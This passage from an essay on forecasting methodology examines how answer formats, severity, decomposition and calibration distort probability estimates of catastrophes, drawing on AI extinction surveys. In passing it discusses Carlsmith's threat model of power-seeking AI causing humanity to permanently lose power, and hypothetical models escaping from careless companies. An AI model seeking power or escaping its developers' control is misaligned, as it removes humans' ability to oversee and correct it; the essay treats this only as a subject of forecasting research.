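People don't always pay enough attention to both numbers in a frequency. Price and Matthews describe an experiment by Yamagishi (1997) in which participants judged cancer riskier when they read that it killed 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when they read it killed 24.14 out of 100. The second rate is nearly twice the first. In another experiment, by Denes-Raj and Epstein (1994), people could win by drawing a red jelly bean from a bin with one red bean in ten or from a bin with between five and nine red beans in a hundred. Many chose the larger bin, which had more red beans but gave them a worse chance of winning. Psychologists call this the *ratio bias*, or *denominator neglect*.

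People can also make the opposite mistake. Price and Matthews asked students to imagine eating at a restaurant where the food turned out to contain harmful bacteria. They told the students that an exposed person had either a 1% or a 20% chance of becoming seriously ill, and that the student was eating alone or was one of 10, 100 or 1,000 diners. The number of diners did not affect the risk, but the 29 students included in the analysis felt safer in bigger groups.

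The same thing happened when students imagined a lottery in which they might win or lose $50. Price and Matthews argue that the effect arose because the size of the group was the number that stood out. A belief in safety in numbers would not explain why a bigger group also makes people expect to win less often. The effect disappeared when the lottery description also stated how many people would be selected. It reversed in a further experiment on a health threat, which gave the number of people affected but not the total.

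An organiser can't always fix this by drawing attention to the neglected number. Bonner and Newell (2008) described cancer in Australia as killing either 100 people a day or 36,500 a year, which is the same rate. Most participants considered the yearly figure riskier, and a minority considered the daily one riskier. Rewording the sentences to emphasise the deaths or the period made no difference.

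For forecasts of catastrophe, the choice of denominator matters most at the bottom of the scale. Suppose someone considers extinction nearly impossible but, like Farah, won't write zero. If the question is "how many chances in 100?", the smallest whole number left is 1, so they answer 1%. If the question is "how many chances in a million?", they may also write 1, which means 0.0001%. Both answers mostly reflect a reluctance to write zero, which the severity of the outcome probably increases.

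### The public survey

In the "1 in *N*" format, the numerator is always 1 and the forecaster chooses the denominator. People often call this giving the odds, but 1 in 20 is a probability of 5%. The odds, as defined earlier, are 1 to 19. The difference hardly matters for rare events.

This format removes the floor that Farah ran into. Each extra zero makes the probability ten times smaller. 1 in 10 million is as easy to write as 1 in 10,000, and easier than its percentage equivalent, 0.00001%. People also see percentages in election forecasts and "1 in *N*" in talk about lotteries, so the format may affect what size of answer seems normal.

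The Forecasting Research Institute tried it on the public alongside its 2022 tournament. It surveyed 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and the US according to Williams, who was writing with the institute. They first gave percentages, and their answers were similar to those of the tournament's forecasters. Their median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, between the tournament's figures of 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. Their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%, also between the two groups' figures.

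The institute then surveyed people from the same sample again, using a different form. It listed ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Participants then filled in the *X* in "1 in *X*".

| Outcome by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in *X*", with examples | Percentage answer divided by "1 in *X*" answer |
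|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

This effect on forecasts is far larger than any other described so far. With a world population of about eight billion, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. A chance of 1 in 30 million means about 270. The same group of people gave both answers, but an official comparing the cost of a safety measure with the lives it might save would draw very different conclusions from them.

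The survey doesn't show whether the "1 in *X*" format, the examples or their combination caused the drop, because the format and the examples changed together. The order was also fixed, and someone who says 5% and is then asked again with a list of very rare events may reasonably suspect that the first answer was too high. To separate these effects, the institute could show some people the same examples as percentages, with lightning at about 0.0003%, and ask others for "1 in *X*" without examples.

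The survey also can't show whether the new form reduced the effect of severity, because it included no mild outcome. If people had given equally low answers for a harmless outcome that was just as improbable, the form would have lowered estimates of all small probabilities without changing severity's influence.

The lower numbers are not necessarily the true ones. The examples may have helped people understand small probabilities, but they may also have worked as *anchors*, numbers that pull an estimate towards themselves whether or not they are relevant. One example was 1 in 10 million, and both medians are within a factor of three of it.

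Karger describes a follow-up that supports this suspicion. When the researchers removed the rarest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest probability left. Karger points out that these people may have been badly calibrated or may just have meant that the risk was very low. In the latter case, the researchers' choice of examples determined the number.

The percentages are no better evidence of people's true beliefs. A separate survey of 395 people in the United States, *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, also found a median of 5% for extinction within 100 years, so the first answer wasn't a fluke. But both surveys used the same format, so they could share the same fault. The medians for 50, 100 and 500 years were 1%, 5% and 20%, all numbers that people commonly use to mean "small" or "smallish".

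The two answers also imply very different comparisons with other risks. A 5% chance of extinction from AI is 15,000 times a given person's chance of dying from lightning, while a 1 in 30 million chance is one hundredth of it. Many participants would probably hesitate over both comparisons. They may have had only a vague sense that the risk was low, which they expressed as a different number in each format.

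### Experts and very small probabilities

When Karger spoke in September 2024, the institute had not yet tried the second form on the tournament's experts or superforecasters, so it was not known whether they would do the same. Their answers might change less, because many AI experts had settled on a number before the tournament began, and superforecasters get a lot of practice with probabilities.

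Even if the new form lowered superforecasters' answers only a thousandfold, instead of several hundred thousandfold, their 0.38% for AI extinction would become about 1 in 263,000. Expertise does not reliably prevent such effects. Slovic and colleagues found that clinicians judged patients less likely to be violent when the answer scale had more room for small probabilities. The effect persisted when the clinicians used frequencies and when they were taught how to make such judgments.

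Comparing a risk with known events can also improve an estimate, sometimes by raising it. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that someone in the United States would die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than 1 in a million. Karger then mentioned that the chance of being killed by lightning was about 1 in 300,000. Rodriguez reasoned that allergic reactions to stings were probably more common than fatal lightning strikes and raised the guess to 1 in 70,000. Karger's figure was about 1 in 50,000.

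The example helped because Rodriguez knew something about both dangers and could say which was more common. It would be harder to say why extinction by AI should be more or less common than death by lightning. This kind of comparison could still weaken the severity effect, because it involves comparing likelihoods rather than severity. But it could strengthen the effect if people compare how frightening the two events are. Examples that nobody fears, like the newborn who becomes president, reduce that risk.

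In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Morris (2023) explains that people usually treat a tiny probability as zero but give it too much weight when asked to think about it. A survey about extinction asks them to think about such probabilities. The institute planned to check whether good forecasters contradict themselves about very small probabilities, and to test their accuracy in simulated worlds where researchers know the right answer. It was also considering asking only whether a risk is higher or lower than a known one, such as being struck by lightning.

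Stan Pinsent, a reader of the post, suggested that forecasters estimate the chance in steps. They would first choose a range, such as 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 or 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. This would stop people from treating 1% as the smallest number available, but the list of ranges has to end somewhere, and people could anchor on the last range too.

In 2024, Karger reported that a large experiment led by Pavel Atanasov was under way and that some ways of asking about low probabilities were producing more accurate answers than others. Only a few hundred people had taken part by then, and Karger did not yet know which methods worked well. The experiment used events with known frequencies, so it could show which formats improve accuracy. An AI catastrophe has no known frequency, and Karger suggests moving toward such questions gradually, for example by asking about the chance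 of death by lightning fifty years from now, when past records are less of a guide.

Another approach is to ask for more than one number. Van Veldhuizen and Wengström (2024) tested 732 people online and found that anchors affected the average, spread and shape of their beliefs. The anchors had less influence when people described a whole distribution than when they gave only its mean. For a rare event, a forecaster could divide 100 points among ranges, putting perhaps 10 on "above 1 in 100", 50 on "between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000" and 40 on "below 1 in 10,000". This would also show how unsure the forecaster was, which matters because, under the caution account, the severity effect should be larger for people who are less sure.

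### Predictions and likelihood judgments

The crudest format is a yes-or-no prediction. When there are only two possible outcomes, "Which team will win?" and "Which team is more likely to win?" should get the same answer, since the sensible prediction is the team more likely to win. Park, Windschitl and colleagues found in *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments* that people treat them as different questions. When 101 participants imagined a coworker asking one or the other, they rated the first as more of a request for a hunch, averaging 3.34 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.88 for the second.

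In the next study, 269 students watched a video of a close basketball game. A coin toss assigned each student a team, and they would get a candy bar if that team won. The video stopped with ten seconds left, when one team had the ball but was a point behind. Among students who predicted the winner, 75.4% picked their own team, compared with only 48.9% of those who judged which team was more likely to win. Both groups chose between two answers, so a finer scale in one group can't explain the difference.

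Park and colleagues then repeated the test with an obstacle race between two athletes. Participants hoped their assigned athlete would win because the result decided whether they got a pleasant task or a dull one. Nearly all of the difference came from people assigned to the athlete in second place. Among them, 82.3% predicted that he would win, but only 44.2% said that he was more likely to. On a six-point scale, the figure was 40%. A further study asked which athlete was "likely" to win and found much the same result, so the word "more" wasn't responsible.

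Asking about likelihood reduced wishful thinking about the race but didn't remove it. The leader's supporters called him the more likely winner 84.7% of the time, while his rival's supporters called him the more likely winner 55.8% of the time. Participants' preferences also influenced the numerical estimates they gave afterwards, although they may have been trying to stay consistent with their earlier answers.

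These experiments were about hope, and the worst possible outcome was a dull writing task, so they don't establish that likelihood questions weaken dread. But if people treat a prediction as a chance to state a hunch, a frightened person could use it to express fear, just as a fan uses it to express loyalty. That is a good reason to ask "how likely is it that AI will cause a catastrophe?" instead of "will AI cause a catastrophe?"

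Predictions are even worse when there are many possible outcomes and none is likely, as with the question "What will AI have done to the world by 2100?" *Prediction that conflicts with judgment* reports that people then feel the result is hard to foresee, so they follow a gut feeling or choose at random, even when they know which outcome is most likely. They do this less when advising someone else.

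Yes-or-no answers also leave out most of what a forecaster knows. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% and someone who puts it at 1 in a million should both predict that it won't happen, even though those forecasts justify very different policies.

### Crossing format with severity

To find out whether a format weakens the severity effect, a researcher has to vary format and severity separately. The simplest design has four groups. Two read the mild version of a matched pair and two read the severe version. For each version, one group answers in percentages and the other in the new format. The researcher then checks whether the gap between the mild and severe groups' probability judgments is smaller in the new format.

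The choice of scale can determine the result. Suppose the groups answering in percentages average 10% for the mild version and 20% for the severe one, and the groups using the new format have the averages in one of the other two rows below.

| Format and result | Mild | Severe | Gap in points | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 10% | 20% | 10 | 0.81 |
| New format lowers every answer | 5% | 10% | 5 | 0.75 |
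| New format removes the severity effect | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, severity still roughly doubles the odds, so the gap in log odds has barely changed. The gap in percentage points has halved because the format lowered both answers. A researcher who looked only at percentage points might conclude that the format had removed half of the severity effect.

A change as large as the one in the public survey would make the mistake almost unavoidable. If the mild and severe answers went from 1% and 2% to 1 in 60 million and 1 in 30 million, the gap would shrink from one percentage point to less than two millionths of a percentage point, even though respondents would still judge the severe outcome twice as likely as the mild one.

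If most people in both versions chose the rarest example on the list, as several did in Karger's follow-up, the gap would be zero in log odds or on any other scale, but only because they had stopped distinguishing between probabilities. To detect this, the researcher should have everyone judge two orchards with very different shares of bad trees and check that their answers for the two differ widely. Because the true share of bad trees is known, the researcher can also see whether a format that narrows the gap makes people more or less accurate.

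Testing a "1 in *N*" form with examples takes eight groups, because the researcher also has to compare each format with and without the examples. It would also need many people, because answers in this format can run from 1 in 100 to 1 in a billion, and that much variation makes a small severity gap hard to detect. Suppose the standard deviation in log odds is 1 for percentages and 4 for "1 in *N*". Even a simple test with four groups would then need about 2,200 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting that the new format had removed a gap of 0.35, the size found when students had £5 at risk. Giving people good evidence about the likelihood, as the orchard picture does, should bring their answers closer together and reduce the number of people needed.

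For AI, the researcher could run the same test on the escaped model and the power stations. Extinction has no matched pair, so the researcher could measure how much a format lowers the answers, but not whether it does so by removing the effect of dread.

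## Asking about likelihood and badness separately

The survey question "How big a risk is AI?" combines likelihood and harm. Someone can reasonably call a 1% chance of a dam failure a bigger risk than a 30% chance of a wet cellar, because the everyday word "risk" covers both how likely an event is and how bad it would be. But nobody can infer a probability from an answer about the size of a risk. Asking about likelihood and harm in different questions should keep the two judgments separate, whatever the answer format.

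This design has four versions. An organiser can ask one person both questions, ask about likelihood before mentioning any decision or consequence (*blinding*), or ask different people each question. They can also break a catastrophe into steps, ask for the probability of each step and multiply the answers (*decomposition*).

AI experts' rankings seem to change when a question lets them combine likelihood and harm. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts separately rated the severity and likelihood of AI risks in their own areas. They all then chose the three of the 24 risks that concerned them most for the next five years. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth for concern but twentieth for severity. The choices alone don't show whether the experts thought this risk was mild but common, which is a good reason for concern, or picked whatever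 came to mind.

### Both questions to one person

A separate question about severity can help Anna, the engineer who overstates the chance of a dam failure to get repairs. She can answer that the flood would be terrible, and then give her real estimate of 5% for the likelihood. She may still say 15% if she thinks the owners will look only at the probability. Ben already believes his 15%, and the severity question may just remind him how bad the flood would be.

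The evidence for asking about likelihood and badness separately is discouraging. In *Communicating risk*, Hayakawa and Marian (2022) gave 80 people ten medical scenarios, such as whether to have a flu shot. Each scenario described the bad effects of declining a treatment and of having it, and gave the percentage of people who suffer one of the two sets of effects. Participants then rated how bad each set was and how likely they were to experience it, on sliders from 0 to 100.

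Each extra point of badness went with 0.29 extra points of likelihood. That is nearly as large as the increase from the real evidence. Each extra percentage point in the probability shown on the screen raised the matching likelihood rating by only 0.34 points.

Supplying the probability helped participants in their forties and older. Each additional point of badness went with 0.40 more points of likelihood when they weren't given the probability, and 0.27 when they were. Among participants aged 30 or under, the figures were 0.27 and 0.28. Supplying the probability therefore removed the extra distortion associated with age, but not the distortion found in both groups. Even when the probability shown was low, averaging 16%, participants gave an average likelihood of 40.9 to the effects they considered worst and 28.9 to those they considered mildest.

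These results don't prove that badness caused the higher answers. Participants rated badness themselves, and an illness may seem worse to someone who expects to catch it. The likelihood slider ran from "not likely at all" to "extremely likely", so an answer of 40 may not have meant 40%. The scenarios also gave the share of people who suffer at least one of several effects, but the question asked about "these negative effects", which some participants may have read as all of them.

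Participants also rated badness before likelihood every time. Reversing the order would be an easy improvement, although the experiment didn't test it.

### Asking before the decision is known

A forecaster who doesn't know what decision depends on a forecast has no reason to adjust it to suit that decision. Levy and Hershey (2008), in *Value-Induced Bias in Medical Decision Making*, tested this with online volunteers who imagined having a serious illness. The illness had two possible diagnoses, and a treatment had the same "small probability" of success for both. Volunteers were randomly assigned to estimate that probability either before or after learning their diagnosis.

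In the first study, volunteers learned that they had the more serious disease, which made treatment an obvious choice. Knowing the diagnosis made no difference to their average estimate. In the second study, they had the less serious disease, and the choice was close. Here, people who wanted the treatment more gave higher probabilities of success, and this link was stronger among those who already knew the diagnosis. They seem to have adjusted the probability to justify their choice, which people with an obvious choice don't need to do.

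This study measured the probability that a treatment works, which is a good outcome. It is therefore evidence that people adjust probability estimates to fit a decision, not that severity raises those estimates. Even the volunteers who answered first, without knowing the diagnosis, knew that the illness was serious.

Harris's experiments give a more direct reason to try blinding. Severity raised estimates when the farmer could still protect his daughter and wanted the estimate to help him decide, so asking for the estimate without mentioning the decision may weaken the effect. An AI company deciding whether to delay a release could ask its safety team for the probability of an accident before the executives say which option they prefer.

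Hiding the consequences is harder. A security engineer can estimate the chance that someone steals a model this year without hearing what the thief would do with it, but will probably guess why the company is asking. People also guard dangerous things more carefully, so the organiser has to describe the precautions while hiding the reason for them. Hiding the consequences is impossible when the question is about the probability of human extinction, because the question has to mention extinction.

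### Different people for each question

If one group rates likelihood and another rates badness, nobody's answer to one question can influence their answer to the other. McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther (2011) used separate groups in *A policy maker's dilemma*, which covered 12 possible terrorist attacks, from a cyberattack to a nuclear explosion. They divided 115 American adults into five groups. One group rated how likely each attack was, one how severe, one how upsetting, one how much they would blame the government for failing to stop it, and one how high a priority it should have in the anti-terrorism budget.

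The budget priorities closely followed severity, with a correlation of 0.94 across the 12 attacks. Their correlation with likelihood was −0.41, which is not distinguishable from zero with so few attacks.

People left likelihood out when they set priorities, which is a different problem from the severity effect. Severity didn't noticeably raise the likelihood ratings, since the more severe attacks tended to get slightly lower ones. Those attacks may really be less likely, though, so their ratings could still be somewhat inflated. McGraw and colleagues measured likelihood on rating scales, not as percentages, so their results are far more about priorities and blame than about probability.

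Experts did much the same in a survey of members of the Decision Analysis Society, whose profession recommends weighing harms by their probability. Some rated how likely 14 attacks were, others rated how much they would blame the government for each, and everyone then set budget priorities. The correlation between an analyst's ratings and priorities averaged 0.63 in the blame group but only 0.23 in the likelihood group.

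In the last study, seeing a ranking of the 12 attacks by likelihood led participants to give likelier attacks higher budget priority. The correlation between priority and likelihood was 0.67 for people who saw the ranking and about zero for those who didn't. The ranking supposedly came from anti-terrorism experts but actually came from ordinary survey participants. The groups had only about 18 people each and the difference was barely significant, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The ranking had no detectable effect on whom people would blame after an attack.

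For AI, one panel could estimate the chance of a catastrophe and another could judge how bad it would be. Showing officials the two answers side by side would discourage them from acting on severity alone. But the panel estimating likelihood would still have to read a description of the catastrophe, just as the people rating a nuclear attack knew what a nuclear attack does. Using separate panels would therefore do little to help Ben unless the organiser also left some of the consequences out of that description.

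### Breaking a catastrophe into steps

Breaking a forecast into steps can hide some severe outcomes from the forecaster, because many steps towards a catastrophe aren't frightening in themselves. A forecaster can estimate whether companies will build a certain kind of AI without picturing a disaster, and the answers are then combined arithmetically.

The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith asked whether, by 2070, power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. He divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

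| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their situation | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
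| This grows until humanity as a whole permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%. Reviewers who gave their own probabilities for the premises reached totals from a tiny fraction of 1% to above 75%. Splitting the estimate into premises let readers see which ones the reviewers disagreed about, though it didn't lead the reviewers to agree.

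Small errors can compound in an argument like this. If all six probabilities are 10% too high, their product is about 77% too high, because 1.1⁶ is about 1.77. If the 10% errors were in random directions, they would partly cancel, and the product would typically be off by about 25%. Errors caused by dread are unlikely to cancel, because dread pushes every answer the same way.

The 77% figure assumes that the probability of every premise can rise by 10%, but Carlsmith's last premise is already at 95%, so the same increase would push it above 100%. If dread instead raised the odds of each premise by 10%, the product would go from 5.1% to 6.3%, an increase of only 22%. Whether decomposition helps depends on how much dread would have inflated a single direct answer. If dread would have doubled that answer, even a product that is 77% too high is a slight improvement.

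Severity probably doesn't affect every premise equally. The first two are about engineering and business, and an organiser could put them to people who don't know the argument's conclusion. The fourth and fifth describe enormous harm. The last asks for the probability that losing power would be terrible enough to count as an existential catastrophe, which is a judgment about badness. Two people with identical forecasts could give it different probabilities because they value different things. An organiser who wanted only the likelihood would stop after the fifth premise and ask about badness separately.

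### How decomposition makes answers too low

People can also misjudge the steps for reasons unrelated to dread. One common mistake is to estimate each step as if the earlier ones hadn't happened. For example, a company might be equally likely to be careless or careful. A careless company has a 30% chance of letting a model escape and, if one does, an 80% chance of failing to notice. For a careful company, the chances are 2% and 10%.

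Averaging the two kinds of company gives a 16% chance of an escape and a 45% chance of failing to notice, which multiply to 7.2%. The correct chance of both is half of 30% × 80% plus half of 2% × 10%, or 12.1%. Multiplying the averages gives too low a figure because an escape is a sign that the company is careless, which should raise the chance that it fails to notice from 45% to about 76%.

Many people are also reluctant to give a probability close to 100%. If all six steps are certain but a cautious forecaster gives each one 90%, the product is 53%. If each step is split in two and the forecaster still gives 90% every time, the product falls to 28%, so an organiser can lower the forecast by adding steps. A list of steps can also leave out other routes to the same disaster. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this combination of errors the "multiple-stage fallacy".

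An overestimate caused by dread could offset these errors, much as the severity effect brought people closer to the truth about the bag of counters. But the offset would be luck, and nobody could detect it from the final number.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divides the probability of an AI catastrophe into four parts and gives them illustrative values. As far as its authors knew, nobody had yet asked experts to estimate those parts. Most published forecasts of AI extinction are still single numbers.

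### When the parts should be added

A catastrophe can also have several possible causes. If only one of them can happen, their probabilities should be added, but people are bad at this. In 2023, Karmarkar and Kupor reported that people judge an outcome less likely when they see the probability of each way it could happen. This is called the *unlikelihood effect*.

In one experiment, Karmarkar and Kupor told people that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Some read that the infection came from one species of flea, while others read about seven species, each accounting for about 8 percentage points of that chance. The total was the same, but people who saw the seven small numbers rated infection as less likely. Karmarkar and Kupor's explanation was that small probabilities make people think of the outcome as unlikely.

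In *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) challenged that explanation. They reanalysed the original data and found that in most of the experiments, most people who saw the separate probabilities answered near the correct total, while a small group gave extremely low answers. They then repeated the flea experiment with 200 people and asked them to explain their answers. People who mentioned the 58% showed no unlikelihood effect, while those who didn't mention it showed a strong one. Some had averaged the seven probabilities instead of adding them, which gives about 8%.

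Helping people remember the total or understand the arithmetic reduced the effect and sometimes eliminated it. Ingendahl and colleagues still consider the effect real, but attribute at least part of it to a few people's trouble with probabilities. If they are right, taking the median of the group's answers would remove much of the problem.

Carlsmith's argument multiplies probabilities, so these experiments don't apply to it directly. They matter more for a survey that lists ways AI could kill everybody, such as an engineered virus, a war or a takeover, and then asks for the overall chance. The organiser can avoid the unlikelihood effect by asking only about the separate causes and adding up the answers. But Farah, who writes 1% because 0% seems reckless, would then write 1% for every cause. With 20 causes, her total would be 20%, even if she considered the whole idea far-fetched.

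### Dividing 100% among outcomes

Another way to keep a frightening outcome in proportion is to ask people to estimate the alternatives at the same time, as the Expert Survey on Progress in AI does. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the survey among researchers who have published at leading AI venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the newest wave, from 2024, under the heading "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The 2023 wave was larger, with 2,778 respondents.

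Respondents to the *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* were asked to assume that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The results cover 2,704 responses.

| Effect on humanity | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, such as people flourishing far more than now | 23% | 10% |
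| On balance good | 29% | 25% |
| Roughly neutral | 21% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 9% | 5% |

The means add up to 100%, but the medians add up to only 75%, because each median is the middle answer for a single outcome.

Asking respondents to divide probability among outcomes has advantages over asking a single question. A respondent who wants to give extinction another ten points has to take them from other outcomes. The format also records mixed views that a question about optimism alone would miss. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that 48% of the respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

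Asking for the probability of outcomes labeled "extremely bad" or "on balance bad" doesn't separate likelihood from badness, because badness defines the outcomes. One respondent may classify a permanent loss of human control as "extremely bad" and another as "on balance bad", even if both consider it equally likely. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) acknowledges that it is unclear which extremely bad outcomes respondents had in mind, and that some mentioned outcomes other than extinction. The number of categories may matter too, since someone with no idea which outcome is more likely could put 20% on each of five outcomes but 50% on each of two.

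Near the end of the survey, respondents also answered a direct question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of three wordings. The median answer was 5% when the stated cause was future AI advances, and also 5% when the wording included "within the next 100 years". The median was 10% when the stated cause was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".

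Those answers can't all be right, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered each version, so no individual had to contradict themselves. Naming a specific cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine, and people gave it a higher probability.

The direct questions also produced higher means than the division, where the mean for extremely bad outcomes was 9%. The mean was 16.2% for the general wording (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026) and 14.4% for the wording with a 100-year limit (*The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025). If anything, the division should have produced the higher mean, because it covers any extremely bad outcome and assumes that very advanced AI already exists.

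Dread could explain this, if respondents gave it more weight when they considered extinction by itself. But the median was 5% for the division and for two of the three direct wordings, so much of the difference probably comes from people who gave very high answers. Some of them may have written 50% to mean that they didn't know, which is harder to do when the other outcomes need some of the probability too. Less extreme answers differed by a smaller amount. Grace and colleagues report that the share of respondents who gave outcomes as bad as extinction at least a 10% chance ranged from 38% for the division to 51% for one of the other questions.

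The survey has no question about a mild outcome with the same probability, so it can't show how much of any answer comes from severity. Who answers can also matter more than how the question is asked. Before a public event at Harvard, the organisers gave their audience an adapted version of the general question, and the mean answer was 50.5%. The audience had chosen to attend, and the wording and answer format differed slightly from the survey's.

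The 5% median is oddly stable. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (AI Impacts, 2022) reports the same median for extremely bad outcomes in 2016 and 2022, although AI changed a great deal in between. In 2023, people who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. AI Impacts takes this as evidence that the result wasn't caused by worried researchers answering more often. That is a fair reading, but the result also suggests that people can arrive at 5% without knowing much about the arguments.

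Some critics suspect that respondents say 5% when they mean something far smaller, and the public's "1 in 30 million" answers might support this. AI Impacts replies that someone who believed 0.0001% and wanted a whole number would write 0% or 1%. This answers the rounding problem well, but it is less convincing if people use 5% to mean "unlikely, but worth worrying about", because the number would then include some judgment about severity.

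### Whether a probability can be free of values

All of these methods assume that a forecaster can report how likely something is without considering how bad it would be to get it wrong. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't do this. The argument runs as follows:

1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain.
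3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. So making value judgments is part of a scientist's work.

Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal amount of poison with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. A sensible person would want much better evidence before declaring the drug safe than before declaring the buckles sound.

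Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 by rejecting the first premise. He argued that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do. Part of his case was that one hypothesis can matter to many decisions, and a mistake would do more harm in some than in others. An engineer who declares a dam "safe" may have used a standard that is strict enough for someone planning an afternoon's fishing below it but too lax for someone planning a school there. If she reports a 1% chance of failure instead, both can use that number to decide.

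Asking about likelihood and badness separately puts Jeffrey's proposal into practice, but Rudner had already raised an objection to it. To report that the chance is 10%, a scientist has to accept the hypothesis that the evidence supports 10%. That hypothesis is uncertain too, because the right figure might be 8% or 15%. So she must again decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.

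Later philosophers developed the objection. Heather Douglas pointed out that scientists make uncertain choices before they reach a probability, such as how to classify an ambiguous tissue sample, and that mistakes in those choices can do harm. Katie Steele argued that scientists who advise governments often have to fit their beliefs into a standard set of categories, and that this forces them to choose which way to err. The weather forecasters in Southeast Asia had this problem when they turned a numerical likelihood into a warning category.

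A defender of Jeffrey can answer that a forecaster can be 10% confident of something without accepting any further claim about the number 10%. This seems right about judged probability, but a person chooses what probability to report, and that choice can depend on what happens if the report is wrong. Gregor Betz, another defender of value-free science, suggests that scientists can hedge their claims until the claims are beyond reasonable doubt. A forecaster might say "between 1% and 30%" instead of 10%. An official can still use that range, although it may be too wide to settle a close decision.

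Even if Rudner's critics never fully answer the objection, forecasts need not rise with severity. An organiser can tell every forecaster to treat an overestimate and an equally large underestimate as equally bad. Forecasters then have no reason to give a higher number out of caution. Choosing this rule is a value judgment, but the judgment is the same for mild and severe outcomes, so it creates no severity gap. Under this rule, Ben could still spend a month reading about floods before he answers.

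## Calibrating on questions that resolve

Ben sincerely believes his 15%, so asking him to be honest or to treat all errors alike may not change it. The water company can instead correct it using a record of his earlier forecasts. If dams he gave a 15% chance of failing have failed only 5% of the time, the company can read his next 15% as 5% without knowing how he reached it.

*Calibration* is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. To measure it, an organiser chooses questions that resemble the one she cares about and are *resolvable*, meaning that she will learn the answers soon enough to score the forecasts. She collects forecasts, waits for the outcomes and groups the forecasts by stated probability. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they gave a 10% probability will have happened, and about half of those they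 gave 50%.

She can use the record to give more weight to forecasters who have done well, but weighting can't remove a bias that everyone shares. If the evidence supports 2% and dread has led three forecasters to say 4%, 5% and 6%, every weighted average of their answers lies between 4% and 6%.

*Recalibration* changes the forecasts themselves. Few organisers have enough outcomes to check every stated probability separately, so they often fit a formula to the whole record:

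corrected log odds = *a* + *b* × stated log odds

Here *a* moves every forecast up or down, and *b* moves forecasts away from 50% if it is above 1 and towards 50% if it is below 1. With *a* at 0 and *b* at 1.5, a forecast of 5% becomes 1.2%. The formula doesn't include severity, so equal forecasts get the same correction whether the event is severe or mild.

### Weighting experts by seed questions

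The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed the best-known way of weighting experts by their records. It suits questions about quantities, such as how many litres a minute will leak through a dam. For each quantity, the expert gives three numbers that the true value should have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These create four ranges, which should contain the true value 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

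Before the real questions, the experts answer *seed questions*, whose answers they don't know but the organiser knows or will soon learn. With 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert's four ranges should contain about 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true values. An overconfident expert, whose ranges are too narrow, might have 5 in each. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly by luck as the expert being scored. For this overconfident expert, it is about 1 in 7,000.

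A second score rewards narrow ranges, since an expert could otherwise do well by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. The organiser then uses the weights to combine the experts' answers to the real question.

This method can give a perfect calibration score to someone with a strong severity effect. Suppose Hugo answers ten seed questions about harmful quantities, such as deaths from a disease, and ten about harmless ones. For the harmful quantities, the true values fall in his four ranges 1, 8, 1 and 0 times, so nine of the ten are below his middle estimate. For the harmless ones, the counts are 0, 1, 8 and 1, so nine of the ten are above it. The combined counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1, which give the best possible calibration score.

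### Sorting a record by severity

Ordinary checks on probabilities can hide the severity effect in the same way. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 1,000 events a 10% chance, and half of the events are severe.

| Events forecast at 10% | Number | Happened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 500 | 30 | 6% |
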